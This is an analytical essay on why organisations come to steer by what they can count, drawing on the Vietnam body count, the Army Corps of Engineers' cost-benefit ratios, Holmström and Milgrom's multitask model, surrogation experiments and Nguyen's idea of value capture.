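By May 1964, MACV's staff had calculated that 86 per cent of operations aimed to defeat the Viet Cong and only 4 per cent supported pacification. The staff told McNamara that pacification deserved more. Westmoreland's strategy cannot explain the imbalance, because the United States had no ground combat units in South Vietnam yet and the Honolulu conference was almost two years away.

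Daddis believes the figures helped shape the strategy. MACV wanted to show progress but found political control hard to measure, so it relied on statistics about the fighting and gave the fighting more and more weight. Lansdale, who worked at the embassy in Saigon in 1966, later made a similar argument, writing that the sheer number of body counts was "a constant influence on military leaders" to give attrition more importance. He was hardly neutral, since his own proposals for measuring the war had been ignored.

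Applying this explanation to headquarters raises two problems. First, it is possible to count how often villagers volunteer information, and MACV had that measure on its list by the end of 1963 but did not use it to guide strategy. Second, most of its senior officers had learned their trade in the Second World War and Korea, and would probably have gone looking for enemy units even if nobody had asked for a number. The figures may have strengthened that preference and made it harder to question, but there is little sign that they created it.

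### Too many measures

MACV's original orders, in 1962, were to help South Vietnam provide for its internal security, defeat the insurgency and resist outside aggression. These tasks might require different forces, such as a small government garrison in every village for the first and a mechanised army for the last. American leaders could not agree which threat was most serious. In 1964, two members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained of a "lack of definition, even confusion" about what the United States was trying to achieve.

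In a chapter called "Measurements without Objectives", Daddis argues that numbers filled this gap. MACV had nearly 80 indicators of progress in December 1963 and more than 100 by the following April. A working group spent six months reviewing about 500 kinds of American and Vietnamese reports. Askonas, drawing on the book based on the dissertation, puts the eventual number of measures at more than 180. In *Judging What's Vital*, a later article for History News Network, Daddis writes that the Army in Vietnam came to produce 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

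Few people had time to work out what any of this meant. At a commanders' conference in November 1966, the progress briefing included 40,660 rounds of naval gunfire and 167 million leaflets dropped, with no analysis of what either had achieved. Thomas Thayer, a senior Pentagon analyst, said later that "quantification became a huge effort, but analysis remained a trivial one". More measures would not have helped until someone decided how much a secure village was worth compared with a dead soldier.

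Askonas uses the variety of measures to argue that Westmoreland was not obsessed with the body count. This fairly corrects the popular story, but an organisation can collect 180 figures and still pay attention to only a few. Daddis is not entirely consistent about this. He argues in general that MACV never found a "dominant indicator", political scientist Scott Gartner's term for an organisation's central measure of performance. Yet his chapter on 1966 describes an "informal hierarchy" of measures topped by the body count, which he calls a dominant indicator.

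The US military headquarters in Vietnam (MACV) collected many figures, and no single one dominated, but it gave the most weight to the number of enemy dead when it judged its units. Having so many figures also let MACV pick the encouraging ones. In March 1966, it reported 27 per cent more large operations, 17 per cent more Viet Cong killed and 16 per cent more air strikes, while admitting that the enemy's strength was "largely undiminished". The increases in operations and air strikes measured only American and allied activity.

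### McNamara's part

McNamara's subordinates knew he wanted numbers. William Colby, who had run the CIA's station in Saigon, recalled that McNamara believed he could control even the intangible parts of war by reducing them to figures. Systems analysis was supposed to go beyond collecting figures and compare different ways of reaching an objective. Enthoven and Smith, who had practised it under McNamara, complained that it never took root in decisions about Vietnam.

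McNamara's analysts in the Systems Analysis Office were among the sharpest critics of the body count. Westmoreland said that detailed studies had shown the count was probably too low. One of these studies apparently used 70 captured enemy documents to confirm the 1966 figure to within 1.8 per cent. The Systems Analysis Office reviewed the same documents and, Mueller reports, concluded that the count was at least 30 per cent too high.

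McNamara had doubts early. At a White House meeting on 18 December 1965, Johnson asked him whether it was true that "no matter what we do in the military field there is no sure victory". "That's right," McNamara answered. "We have been too optimistic." Around the same time, he put the chance of success by early 1967 at fifty-fifty. Seven weeks after the meeting, he and Rusk made attrition one of the goals for the year. He may have thought it was the best option available, and a gamble on those odds can be rational.

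By the autumn of 1966, McNamara was less hopeful. He warned Johnson that he could not see how to end the war soon, and he wanted more effort to go into pacification. That October, however, he visited a division in Vietnam and showed his displeasure that its body count was lower than another unit's. The officers there saw his displeasure but could not read his advice to Johnson.

In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), in a passage that Daddis quotes, McNamara defended the count as a consequence of the strategy. "One of Westy's objectives" was to reach the crossover point, he wrote, so they needed some idea of what losses the enemy had suffered and could sustain. This reasonably explains why MACV needed a total for the whole country, but it leaves out his own part in setting the objective and his demands for figures since 1962. It also doesn't explain why he compared one division with another.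 Estimating the enemy's total losses didn't require ranking American commanders, and the ranking gave them a reason to inflate the total. Elsewhere in the book, he accepted responsibility for how the government had monitored progress and admitted that he had misunderstood the nature of the war.

### What commanders were competing for

The 25th Infantry Division turned this kind of comparison into a contest called "Best of the Pack". A platoon earned 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for a captured machine gun or other weapon that needed a crew, and 200 for a tactical radio. It lost 500 points for each of its own men killed. The total was the platoon's "index of efficiency". Fifty possible bodies therefore offset one death in the platoon. The contest counted possible kills even though MACV's rules barred units from reporting probable ones.

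The contest gave no points for good relations with villagers. Robert Osborn, an Army major who had served in Quang Ngai province, told a conference in 1966 that he counted it as a success when a villager warned troops about mines on the road, and as a failure when the villager kept quiet. Such a warning could help a platoon's score only by preventing a death, which would have taken off 500 points. Whoever designed the scoring chose the weights, so the platoon leaders who competed under it did not need to decide whether killing mattered more than winning people over.

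The body count also influenced officers whose superiors did not press them about it. Donald Seibert commanded a brigade assigned to local security, under a general who put no undue emphasis on body counts. When his own count stayed low, Seibert wondered whether his tactics were too cautious or his intelligence poor. He reviewed his operations and concluded that his battalions were doing their job and that the enemy was avoiding them, which was good news for a brigade protecting villages.

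Arthur Collins, who commanded the 4th Infantry Division, wrote in 1966 that the objective in a limited war was to neutralise the enemy's influence among the people, rather than destroy his military machine. Yet he told his principal subordinates that a unit that has a fight and gets no body count "is not pushing in the way it should". The statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Collins was talking about units that had already found the enemy. But a subordinate would have found the second much easier to act on. He could produce a body count by the end of the day, whereas nobody had given him a way to measure the enemy's influence.

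The Army's preference for aggressive fighting would have pushed commanders in the same direction as the body count, and so did their orders to search for and destroy enemy units. The change of command in 1968 helps separate the effect of the count from that of the orders. Creighton Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland that year, thought success should be measured by the security of the population, not the body count. If the strategy had been what kept the count important, the count should have begun to matter less under Abrams.

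But Abrams never revised MACV's measures, and that December the Ninth Infantry Division began Operation Speedy Express. Askonas notes that Abrams himself then promoted Ewell. Officers in the Delta might reasonably have concluded that killing still came before security, although Abrams believed the opposite.

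## Why do organisations steer by what they can count?

Civilian organisations also steer by numbers that their own leaders consider inadequate, as Abrams's headquarters did. Scholars have offered explanations that do not depend on war. Outsiders may distrust officials' judgement, managers may need to compare unlike things, or rewards may draw people towards measured tasks. Each of these explains why an organisation might want a number. Accounting for default ends also requires explaining why it settles on one number and not another, which is harder.

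### Distrust and the Army's engineers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020) that quantitative rigour arises from political and social pressures. Officials can rely on their own judgement when people trust it. But if outsiders suspect them of favouritism or incompetence, they need a way of deciding that does not seem to depend on them, and a public rule of calculation provides one.

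On this view, heavy reliance on calculation is often a sign of weakness. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter gives the example of American accountants. In the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the profession argued that figures alone never gave investors enough information and often misled them, so accountants had to be free to interpret them. Government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and had to set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything.

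Porter's best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, flood defences and waterways. According to the summary of *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of his book, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need to standardise its methods. Congress did not press it to do so either, because the members who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not check its calculations very closely.

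In 1927, Congress told the Corps to study all the country's major river basins. The engineers made some use of estimated benefits and costs to discipline their growing programmes, according to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). The Flood Control Act of 1936, which Porter described as one of Congress's "heroic efforts" to "control its own bad habits", then wrote the comparison into law. It allowed the federal government to take part in flood control if the benefits, whoever received them, exceeded the estimated costs, and if people's lives and social security would be at risk without the work. Only the first condition could readily be expressed as a ratio. From then on, the Corps had to find a ratio of benefits to costs above one before Congress could authorise a flood-control project.

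The act changed little at first because the methods of calculation remained loose, but opposition tightened them. The laws of the Depression years greatly increased spending on water projects, which gave more people a reason to object. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as interference with free enterprise, and railroads objected to canals for much the same reason. Both sent representatives to the congressional hearings, where they argued in the language of the new law. The electricity companies said that the Corps had exaggerated the benefits of its dams by ignoring how power use varies over the day. The Corps also had to explain how it forecast freight on a waterway and what interest rates it assumed. Its opponents won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend a figure by appealing to its own discretion.

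Fights with other agencies did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency depended on whether flood control or irrigation would bring more benefit. The agencies calculated the benefits by different methods and reached contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade.

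In 1946, several agencies set up a subcommittee to find "mutually acceptable" ways of estimating benefits and costs. It produced the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950). The agencies failed to negotiate uniform methods, so they had to look for a justification in economic theory, and they increasingly hired academic economists to supply it. As Porter (2007) points out in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, engineers had practised cost–benefit analysis before economists joined them. The engineers gave up some of their independence to get figures that their rivals would accept.

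Outsiders still check the Corps in this way. GAO's *Evaluations of Flood Risk Management Projects Could Benefit from Increased Transparency* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Corps had followed a six-step planning process, consistent with its guidance, in all eight studies it reviewed. An auditor can establish this without deciding whether any of the projects was a good idea.

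However, numbers do not always settle disputes. People in the Chehalis Basin in Washington state have fought over flood control for more than a century. According to an account from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, benefit-cost analysis failed to calm the dispute and even contributed to the gridlock. Experts can also sometimes keep their authority without hiding their judgement. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of environmental risk assessment, where everyone knows that values and assumptions influence the results. The reviewer thinks the field is stronger for admitting this.

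A measure that people adopt out of distrust can still be a good one. In *On the virtues and disadvantage of quantification for democratic life*, Porter describes the randomised clinical trial as a social technology with a persuasive scientific rationale, even though political and social demands have helped to shape it.

Distrust explains fairly well why the Corps's calculations became explicit and uniform, but not why they were in dollars. Congress had required the comparison of benefits with costs before the worst of the fighting began, and at the Kings River both agencies already had such figures. Outsiders can check any public rule that leaves little to discretion, including one that counts the households a dam protects. Distrust is therefore a reason not to rely on an engineer's unrecorded impressions, but it does not determine which measure to use instead.

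### Putting unlike things on one scale

The Kings River directive told officials to weigh flood control against irrigation. Flood control keeps water off land and irrigation puts water on it, so there is no obvious way to tell which of the two a project provides more of. Officials could compare them only by converting both into a common unit. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998) call this commensuration, which they define as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". Money is the most familiar such metric, and a score in a school or hospital ranking is another.

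Suppose two proposed levees would each cost $3 million and prevent one flood that would otherwise destroy every house behind the levee. Levee A protects 10 houses worth $500,000 each, and levee B protects 40 houses worth $100,000 each. The benefits are $5 million for A and $4 million for B, so the benefit-cost ratios are about 1.67 and 1.33. Both levees pass the test of the 1936 act, and A ranks higher.

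This conversion has advantages. An official in Washington who has never seen either valley can rank the levees and put a harbour and an irrigation canal on the same list. The people behind levee B can find out why they lost, and may challenge the price put on their houses. Insurance depends on the same kind of work. Bridges and Woolcock note in *Measuring What Matters*, a guide to the use of data in public administration, that modern insurance is possible because actuaries can quantify many kinds of risk across time, places and groups of people.

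But the $5 million total no longer shows the number of households. It could stand for ten expensive houses, fifty cheap ones or a good harvest. If the planners had counted households, B would have come first by four to one. The total also leaves out who receives the benefit, though in this the planners would be following the act, which told them to count benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue".

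Things without a price are harder still to include. Suppose a dam would flood a burial ground that the families who use it regard as beyond price. The planner can enter a figure that the families reject, or leave the line blank, which adds nothing to the total, just as a zero would. These are the two options in Yankelovich's second step. Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power and argue that calling something incommensurable also has political stakes. Here, the families would be disputing the planner's right to weigh their loss against everyone else's gains.

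American rules allow planners to put the burial ground in a separate paragraph. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) explains that federal agencies must generally quantify benefits and costs, but may also consider things that are difficult or impossible to quantify, such as human dignity and fairness. But the paragraph then has to compete with the ratio. In an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, one interviewee said it was hard to explain that a project was better than its ratio suggested. The case for preventing deaths or reducing risk downstream had to be made "in words", and it was "pretty hard to convince anybody else". Protecting lives had been part of the second condition in the 1936 act.

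Later rules made the dollar figure more important. The federal guidelines of 1983 focused on "national economic development" (NED), and National Academies slides on their history sum up the result as "Higher NED Numbers Win". According to the slides, Congress called for broader guidelines in 2007, overrode the revised version for the Corps in 2014, and called for breadth again in 2020. Two years later, Ehrenwerth, Jones and colleagues (2022) were still working towards "a more comprehensive approach" in *Enhancing Benefits Evaluation for Water Resources Projects*, a report that the Corps paid for. So people knew that the measure was too narrow and tried more than once to widen it.

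The need to compare options explains the choice of measure better than distrust does. Planners can rank options by a measure only if it exists for all of them. They cannot use the number of houses saved from flooding to choose between a levee and a harbour, but they can estimate a dollar benefit for both. They may therefore choose a measure because it applies to every option, even if another would reveal more about each option separately. Dollars also suited the 1936 test because costs are in dollars, and a ratio can show whether benefits exceed costs only if both are in the same unit. Planners may know that a levee would protect forty households for $3 million, but that does not show whether it is worth building.

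Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist writing in the *Boston Review*, argues more broadly that policymakers first committed themselves to quantification, and only later to a view of wellbeing as largely prosperity, health and other things that are fairly easy to price. If so, the need for comparable figures helped to determine the end they pursued. The Corps fits this account only partly, because Congress wanted to control floods, and members wanted projects for their districts, before the agencies agreed on how to price the benefits. But once the agencies agreed, the prices influenced which floods the Corps controlled.

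### A worker with two tasks

An employer who knows exactly what she wants, trusts her staff and has nothing to compare can still end up with too much of whatever she measures, because of how she pays for it. The economist Bengt Holmström learned about this in his first job, which he recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016). The Finnish company Ahlstrom hired him at 23 to run a huge mathematical model that would help managers plan investment across its factories. When he visited the factories to collect data, people wanted to know which numbers to give him so that the model would allocate them enough money. After some months he advised the company to give up the project.

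The standard economic theory of incentives that developed over the following years treated a job as a single task. The employer could not observe effort, so she paid for results. Stronger incentives made the worker try harder but also made his pay depend more on luck, and the best contract balanced the two. This did not explain why most employees receive a fixed wage, even in jobs where good measures of output exist. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained much of this by modelling a worker with more than one task.

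In the version that matters here, the worker spends *m* hours on a measured task and *u* hours on an unmeasured one. An hour of either is equally tiring, so the strain on him depends only on the total hours, *m* + *u*. Holmström and Milgrom assume that he is happy to work up to some limit and needs extra pay only to go beyond it. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at some rate for measured performance. The unmeasured task is essential, meaning the job is worth nothing to her if *u* is zero, however large *m* is.

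Suppose a worker willingly works eight hours a day, spending *m* hours on a task that is measured and *u* hours on one that isn't, and the value of the day's work is *m* × *u*. On a flat wage, he has no reason to prefer either task. If his employer asks him to spend four hours on each, he does, and the value is 4 × 4 = 16.

Now suppose she offers a bonus of 2 for each hour on the measured task. If he works *T* hours in all, let the strain of going past eight be (*T* − 8)²/2, in the same units as the bonus and the value. An extra hour then adds about *T* − 8 to the strain, so he keeps working until that equals the bonus of 2, at ten hours. He spends all ten on the measured task, because an hour on the other would tire him just as much and earn no bonus. The value is 10 × 0 = 0. If the employer looked only at the measured task, she would see it rise from four hours a day to ten and might think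 the bonus was a great success.

A smaller bonus does no better. At a rate of 0.1, he works 8.1 hours, still all on the measured task, and the value is still zero. Measuring the same task more accurately wouldn't help either, since the example already assumes no error. The employer does best by paying no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom proved that this holds for any job that meets their conditions, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. In his lecture, Holmström drew the lesson that "even perfectly measured activities may be left without any incentive".

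In this model, an employer can have an accurate, cheap measure and still leave it out of workers' pay because she understands how they would respond to it. Drift towards the measure is therefore not inevitable. The employer can also encourage the unmeasured task by removing the reward for neglecting it.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. Suppose instead that the worker is happy to spend four hours on each task, and that extra time on one does not make the other more tiring. His cost might then be (*m* − 4)² + (*u* − 4)². A bonus of 4 an hour raises *m* to 6 and leaves *u* at 4, so the value is 24. Subtracting 4 for his extra effort leaves 20, which is better than the original 16, so the employer should use the measure here. Similarly, Holmström and Milgrom argue that the case for paying teachers by test results is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it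 easier to teach reasoning as well than if the two compete for lesson time.

Sometimes the employer can also divide the work differently. With two workers of the first kind, both on flat wages, she gets eight hours a day on each task, for a value of 64. If she gives each worker one task and offers the bonus of 2 only to the one whose work she can measure, he works ten hours while his colleague still works eight. The value rises to 80, or 78 after subtracting the cost of his extra effort. Holmström and Milgrom show more generally that employers should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another. This doesn't help when a single act involves both, as when a machinist has to choose between speed and care on the same part.

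Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the model recommends. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied American electronics manufacturers, some of which sold through employees on fixed wages and some through independent agents working entirely on commission. Firms were more likely to use employees where it was hard to measure an individual's sales, or where work other than selling was important. In fast-food chains, franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, whereas managers of the chains' own restaurants, which were otherwise much the same, typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Holmström and Milgrom explain this difference by ownership, since a franchisee, unlike an employed manager, loses by neglecting the long-term value of the business. The evidence fits the model, but firms may have had other reasons for these arrangements.

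The model shows what a well-informed employer would do, but real firms sometimes get it wrong. The American bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch managers to sell more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, according to figures Holmström cites, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

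Removing the bonus may not be enough either, because people also work for promotion and approval. Holmström notes that changing only a firm's accounting system can greatly alter what its employees do, since they take the measures as a sign of what management wants. They then put more effort into the more visible parts of their work. Officers in Vietnam received no cash for a high body count, but many believed their careers depended on it. An employer who wants to leave a measure out of the contract also has to leave it out of promotion decisions, and her staff have to believe that she has.

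When several measures are available in the model, the worker favours whichever brings him the most reward for an hour's effort. In the example, if the employer offered 2 an hour for one task and 3 for another, the worker would spend all his time on the second. The employer, however, should prefer measures that add new information about what the worker did and that rise and fall with the value of his work. A measure of part of the job may deserve no weight at all, even if it is easy to take.

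The model takes the value of the work as given, so it cannot explain where the employer's end comes from. But most employers in a large organisation are also subordinates. If a division commander's superiors judged him mainly by his body count, he had the same reason to favour it as his battalion commanders did, and he could raise it by rewarding them for higher counts. This helps to explain how the count spread down the chain of command, but not why anyone at the top asked for it.

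## Do people come to want the number itself?

If the employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model withdraws her bonus, the worker goes back to spending four hours on each task. He never cared about the measured task, so the harm stops when the payments do. But a real person who has worked towards a number for years may come to want it for its own sake, and then she will keep pursuing it even when nobody pays her to. Psychologists and accounting researchers have tested parts of this idea in experiments, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued for a version of the whole idea.

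### The same trade-off in numbers and in words

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) tested whether people choose differently when only one side of a trade-off is given in numbers. They ran 21 preregistered experiments with 23,239 participants.

In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe had the better rating but cost more. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers (5.0 against 3.0) and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers ($400 against $100) and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone was told the range of possible prices and ratings, so they could work out that each cash symbol stood for $100. Hotel Luxe was the choice of 51.6 per cent of those who saw ratings as numbers, but only 33 per cent of those who saw prices as numbers.

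The gap between $100 and $400 might simply look bigger than the gap between one symbol and four, so the researchers varied the format. They compared percentage grades with letter grades, numbers with words, and numbers with bars filled to the matching length. In the conference experiment, participants had a key in front of them that translated each word into its score. The table shows the share of people who chose the option that was better on the first attribute named.

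| Choice | First attribute in numbers | Second attribute in numbers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (rating or price) | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Intern (management or calculus grade) | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site (connectedness or sustainability) | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Promotion (likely to advance or likely to stay) | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Hiring for a cash bonus (maths or angles score) | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
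| Charity, in person (finance or culture score) | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Charity, national sample (finance or culture score) | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

A gap of 18.6 points means at least 18 or 19 people in every hundred would have picked the other hotel if the format had been reversed.

The promotion experiment also had two comparison groups. When both attributes were in numbers, 27.9 per cent chose the employee who was more likely to advance, and when both were in words, 32.7 per cent did. This difference was not statistically significant. So the participants had a fairly stable preference, which the researchers could push in either direction by putting only one attribute in numbers.

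In the hiring experiment, participants picked a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. The maths score was the better guide to trivia performance. People who saw the angles score in numbers relied on it too much and earned 6 per cent less than the others. But the same preference for numbers can help if the more informative attribute is the one shown in numbers.

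Chang and colleagues attribute the effect to "comparison fluency," or how easily people can judge the difference between two values. To test this, they asked people to choose between two proposed parks, one better for the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the equivalent but more awkward 51/68 and 23/92. Putting the community benefit in numbers raised support for the more beneficial park by 9 points when the scores were round, but lowered it by nearly 6 when they were awkward. People apparently wanted whatever was easiest to compare, and awkward fractions are harder to read than a bar.

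In the national sample, the effect was larger among people who felt comfortable with numbers. Their scores on a test of numerical skill made no difference. If the same is true of managers, an organisation that promotes people for being comfortable with numbers will promote those most likely to give numbers too much weight. The effect reflects the same need for comparison that led the Corps of Engineers to use dollars, but here it appears in individuals who have no superior to satisfy.

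However, the numbers did not change what people said was important. In a separate experiment about restaurants, the researchers asked whether cost or travelling time mattered more. Cost mattered more to 72.4 per cent of those who saw cost in numbers and 76.4 per cent of those who saw travelling time in numbers, which is no real difference. Yet in the same scenario, the format had strongly affected which restaurant people chose. The participants resemble the manager whose spreadsheet has no column for morale, except that they had information about both cost and travelling time.

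### Mistaking the measure for the strategy

In organisations, a number is often a proxy for something else, and people can begin to treat the proxy as the thing itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation* (2012). For example, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers may start to act as if satisfaction were the score on the customer survey. She might then approve a plan to have staff ask for high marks and reject one to fix the product.

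Choi and colleagues explained surrogation by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier, related one without noticing the switch. People at a firm may ask whether a decision will raise the survey score instead of whether it will please customers, because the score question is easier and the firm has already said that the two are connected.

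In two experiments, surrogation was most common when managers' pay depended on one measure of a strategy. It was less common when their pay depended on several, presumably because having several measures reminds people that none of them is the strategy. The managers were not just trying to earn more, because surrogation persisted without the incentive, and even when raising the measure left them worse off. Later work by Paul Black and others found that just giving managers a measure could produce surrogation, even after telling them that it counted no more than other measures towards their pay.

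The worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model knows exactly what his employer wants, so he would never mistake the measure for it. A manager who has confused the survey score with satisfaction thinks she is doing what her employer wants.

Pay may still help cause the confusion. Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people whose pay depended on a measure first distorted their decisions in order to raise it, then changed their beliefs about how the measure affected the outcome, perhaps to make those beliefs fit what they had already done. When Bentley let people explain their decisions in writing, they distorted their decisions less and surrogated less. The shift in beliefs is better evidence of a change of mind than a choice between two hotels, but the change was in what people believed about the measure, and they could still want the same outcome as before.

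In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same three researchers also found that managers who helped select a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without selecting it did not have this effect. They concluded that taking part in the choice appeared to be both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one study.

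If this is right, people who choose an end are somewhat less likely to replace it with its measure. Most people in a large organisation work towards ends that someone else chose, so they would get less of this protection. A firm that consults its staff about strategy but lets the board decide may get little of the benefit, however sincere the consultation.

Thinking harder may also reduce surrogation. In the brain-imaging experiment *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, people who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity surrogated less. This fits the idea that surrogation is a mental shortcut, although people who are less prone to it may simply be slower and more careful in general.

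### When a score takes over a person's values

Surrogation is a mistake that a manager might be grateful to have pointed out, but in *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes something that people may welcome. He tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners if they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

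Nguyen calls this value capture and gives three conditions for it. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings offer an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified, standardised or numerical. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. The idea resembles Winner's reverse adaptation, but Nguyen is mainly concerned with what happens to the people whose values change.

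Using a number does not by itself count as capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after long days at a laptop may aim for a daily step count, because it is easier to act on than "feel less stiff". If she checks every few months whether the walking has helped, and would give up the step count if it had not, she is still using the count as a means to her own aim.

Nguyen distinguishes two forms of capture. In wholesale capture, the values people say they hold change. For example, a person who entered a career for the joy of it now says he is in it for the money. In application capture, people describe their values as they always did but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic may still say she cares about truth and understanding but judge each of her articles by its citation count, so asking her what she values would not reveal the capture.

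The experiments support application capture better than wholesale capture, because Chang and colleagues found that participants' choices shifted while what they said was important stayed the same. But the surveys took only two to five minutes, and each participant's choice could have been a momentary slip. Nguyen claims that the number continues to dominate a part of someone's life, and showing that requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

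His evidence for this comes mostly from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, students often had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because schools had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving local communities. Afterwards, according to Espeland and Sauder, the rankings dominated most applicants' online discussions. Many schools gave up their missions to improve the figures that counted most in the ranking, such as the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates.

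Nguyen accepts that the schools may have kept their values and merely responded to pressure, since they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. He thinks the students, however, came to value the rank itself. But employers look at the rankings too, so a student who wanted only a good job would also have tried to get into the highest-ranked school. Espeland and Sauder judged from what people wrote online that a majority cared about the rank directly, which is hard to check.

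His example from the United Nations has a similar problem. The Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it published a long report explaining how much the ranking oversimplified. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report and came to care a great deal about their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Such rewards therefore can't explain their interest, but a wish to look good to voters and other governments, who also read rankings, still could.

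A better test would be to take the number away. If John and Shelley had lost their Fitbits on the second day and gone happily to the opera, the step count would only have been crowding out values they still held. If they had stayed outside pacing the square, we could fairly say their values had changed. Testing for surrogation without pay comes closer to this, but these experiments do not show that people's values change permanently.

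### Why an accurate measure could still do harm

Nguyen does not think capture is always wrong, and he does not blame it on bad metrics or coercion. People buy step counters, for example, because they want the motivation. He once argued that capture violates a person's autonomy, but dropped that argument after reading philosophers, many of them feminists, who stress how much other people shape everyone's values. He now argues that an institution's values are unlikely to fit the people who adopt them.

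Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to value partly by trial. They take up a goal, pursue it for a while, and notice whether they are absorbed or bored. When Nguyen began rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and he came home restored. Other climbers thrive on the difficulty scale, and there was nothing wrong with it.

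Institutions can't adjust their measures to each person in this way, because they have to collect the same figure from people in very different circumstances. Nguyen borrows Porter's example of the hide, an old English unit of land equal to what an average family needed to live on. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in a dry place, and only people who knew the area could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so officials can use it from a distance, but a family that receives exactly ten acres may still go hungry. Better surveying would not help, because officials can use the acre from a distance only if its size doesn't depend on the soil.

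The same can be true of exercise. Suppose two friends each have five free hours a week. An hour of walking is worth 4 to the first and 2 to the second, and an hour of climbing is worth 2 to the first and 4 to the second. If each spends all five hours on the activity that suits them better, each gets 20. If both adopt a perfectly accurate step count as their goal, both walk, and the second friend gets only 10. If they adopted a climbing score instead, the first friend would get only 10.

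Nguyen's test for a good fit is not entirely reliable, though. He treats interest and engagement as signs that a person's values suit her, but he also says that captured people can be wholehearted, energetic and motivated. A banker who loves watching his bonus grow seems to pass the test. Nguyen could answer that the banker never found out what else he might have loved, but that is true of most people who settle early on a vocation. The argument gives good reason to expect that borrowed values will often fit badly, but it can't establish that everyone who has them is worse off.

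Nguyen's own career is an example of a bad fit. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, which draws on his 2026 book of the same name, nobody told him to care about the rankings of philosophy journals, but everyone around him talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list. He grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession, then stopped pursuing the rankings and followed his curiosity. His boredom suggests that the capture was incomplete, since someone who wanted only the ranking would have had less reason to be bored.

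According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Score*, Nguyen thinks that scoring in games frees players to solve problems creatively, while scoring in institutions leads to rigid policies and distorted values. In the 2024 paper, he described games as a brief refuge from the complexity of real values, because players always know what to aim for and how well they have done. Part of the difference must be that games end. A player can want nothing but points for an hour and then stop, whereas journal rankings matter every time a philosopher interviews for a job.

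### What strangers need from a shared number

Simple measures also let strangers work together. Two soldiers from different counties can both check that the king has given them ten acres. A student can change schools because staff at her new school can understand her grades more easily than a teacher's long description of her essays. If everyone insisted on values tailored to their own lives, they would find it hard to agree on a target or to tell whether anyone had met it.

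Nguyen accepts most of this. In a slightly fictionalised story from his own university, the humanities departments united against budget cuts and agreed on two targets, 5 per cent more faculty posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to add creativity and a diversity of intellectual interests, but a changing group of representatives could not have tracked those over the years. He calls such cases value swamping rather than value capture, because no outsider imposed the targets. Even so, many departments had to agree on the goals, and in doing so they left out whatever people could not easily explain to one another.

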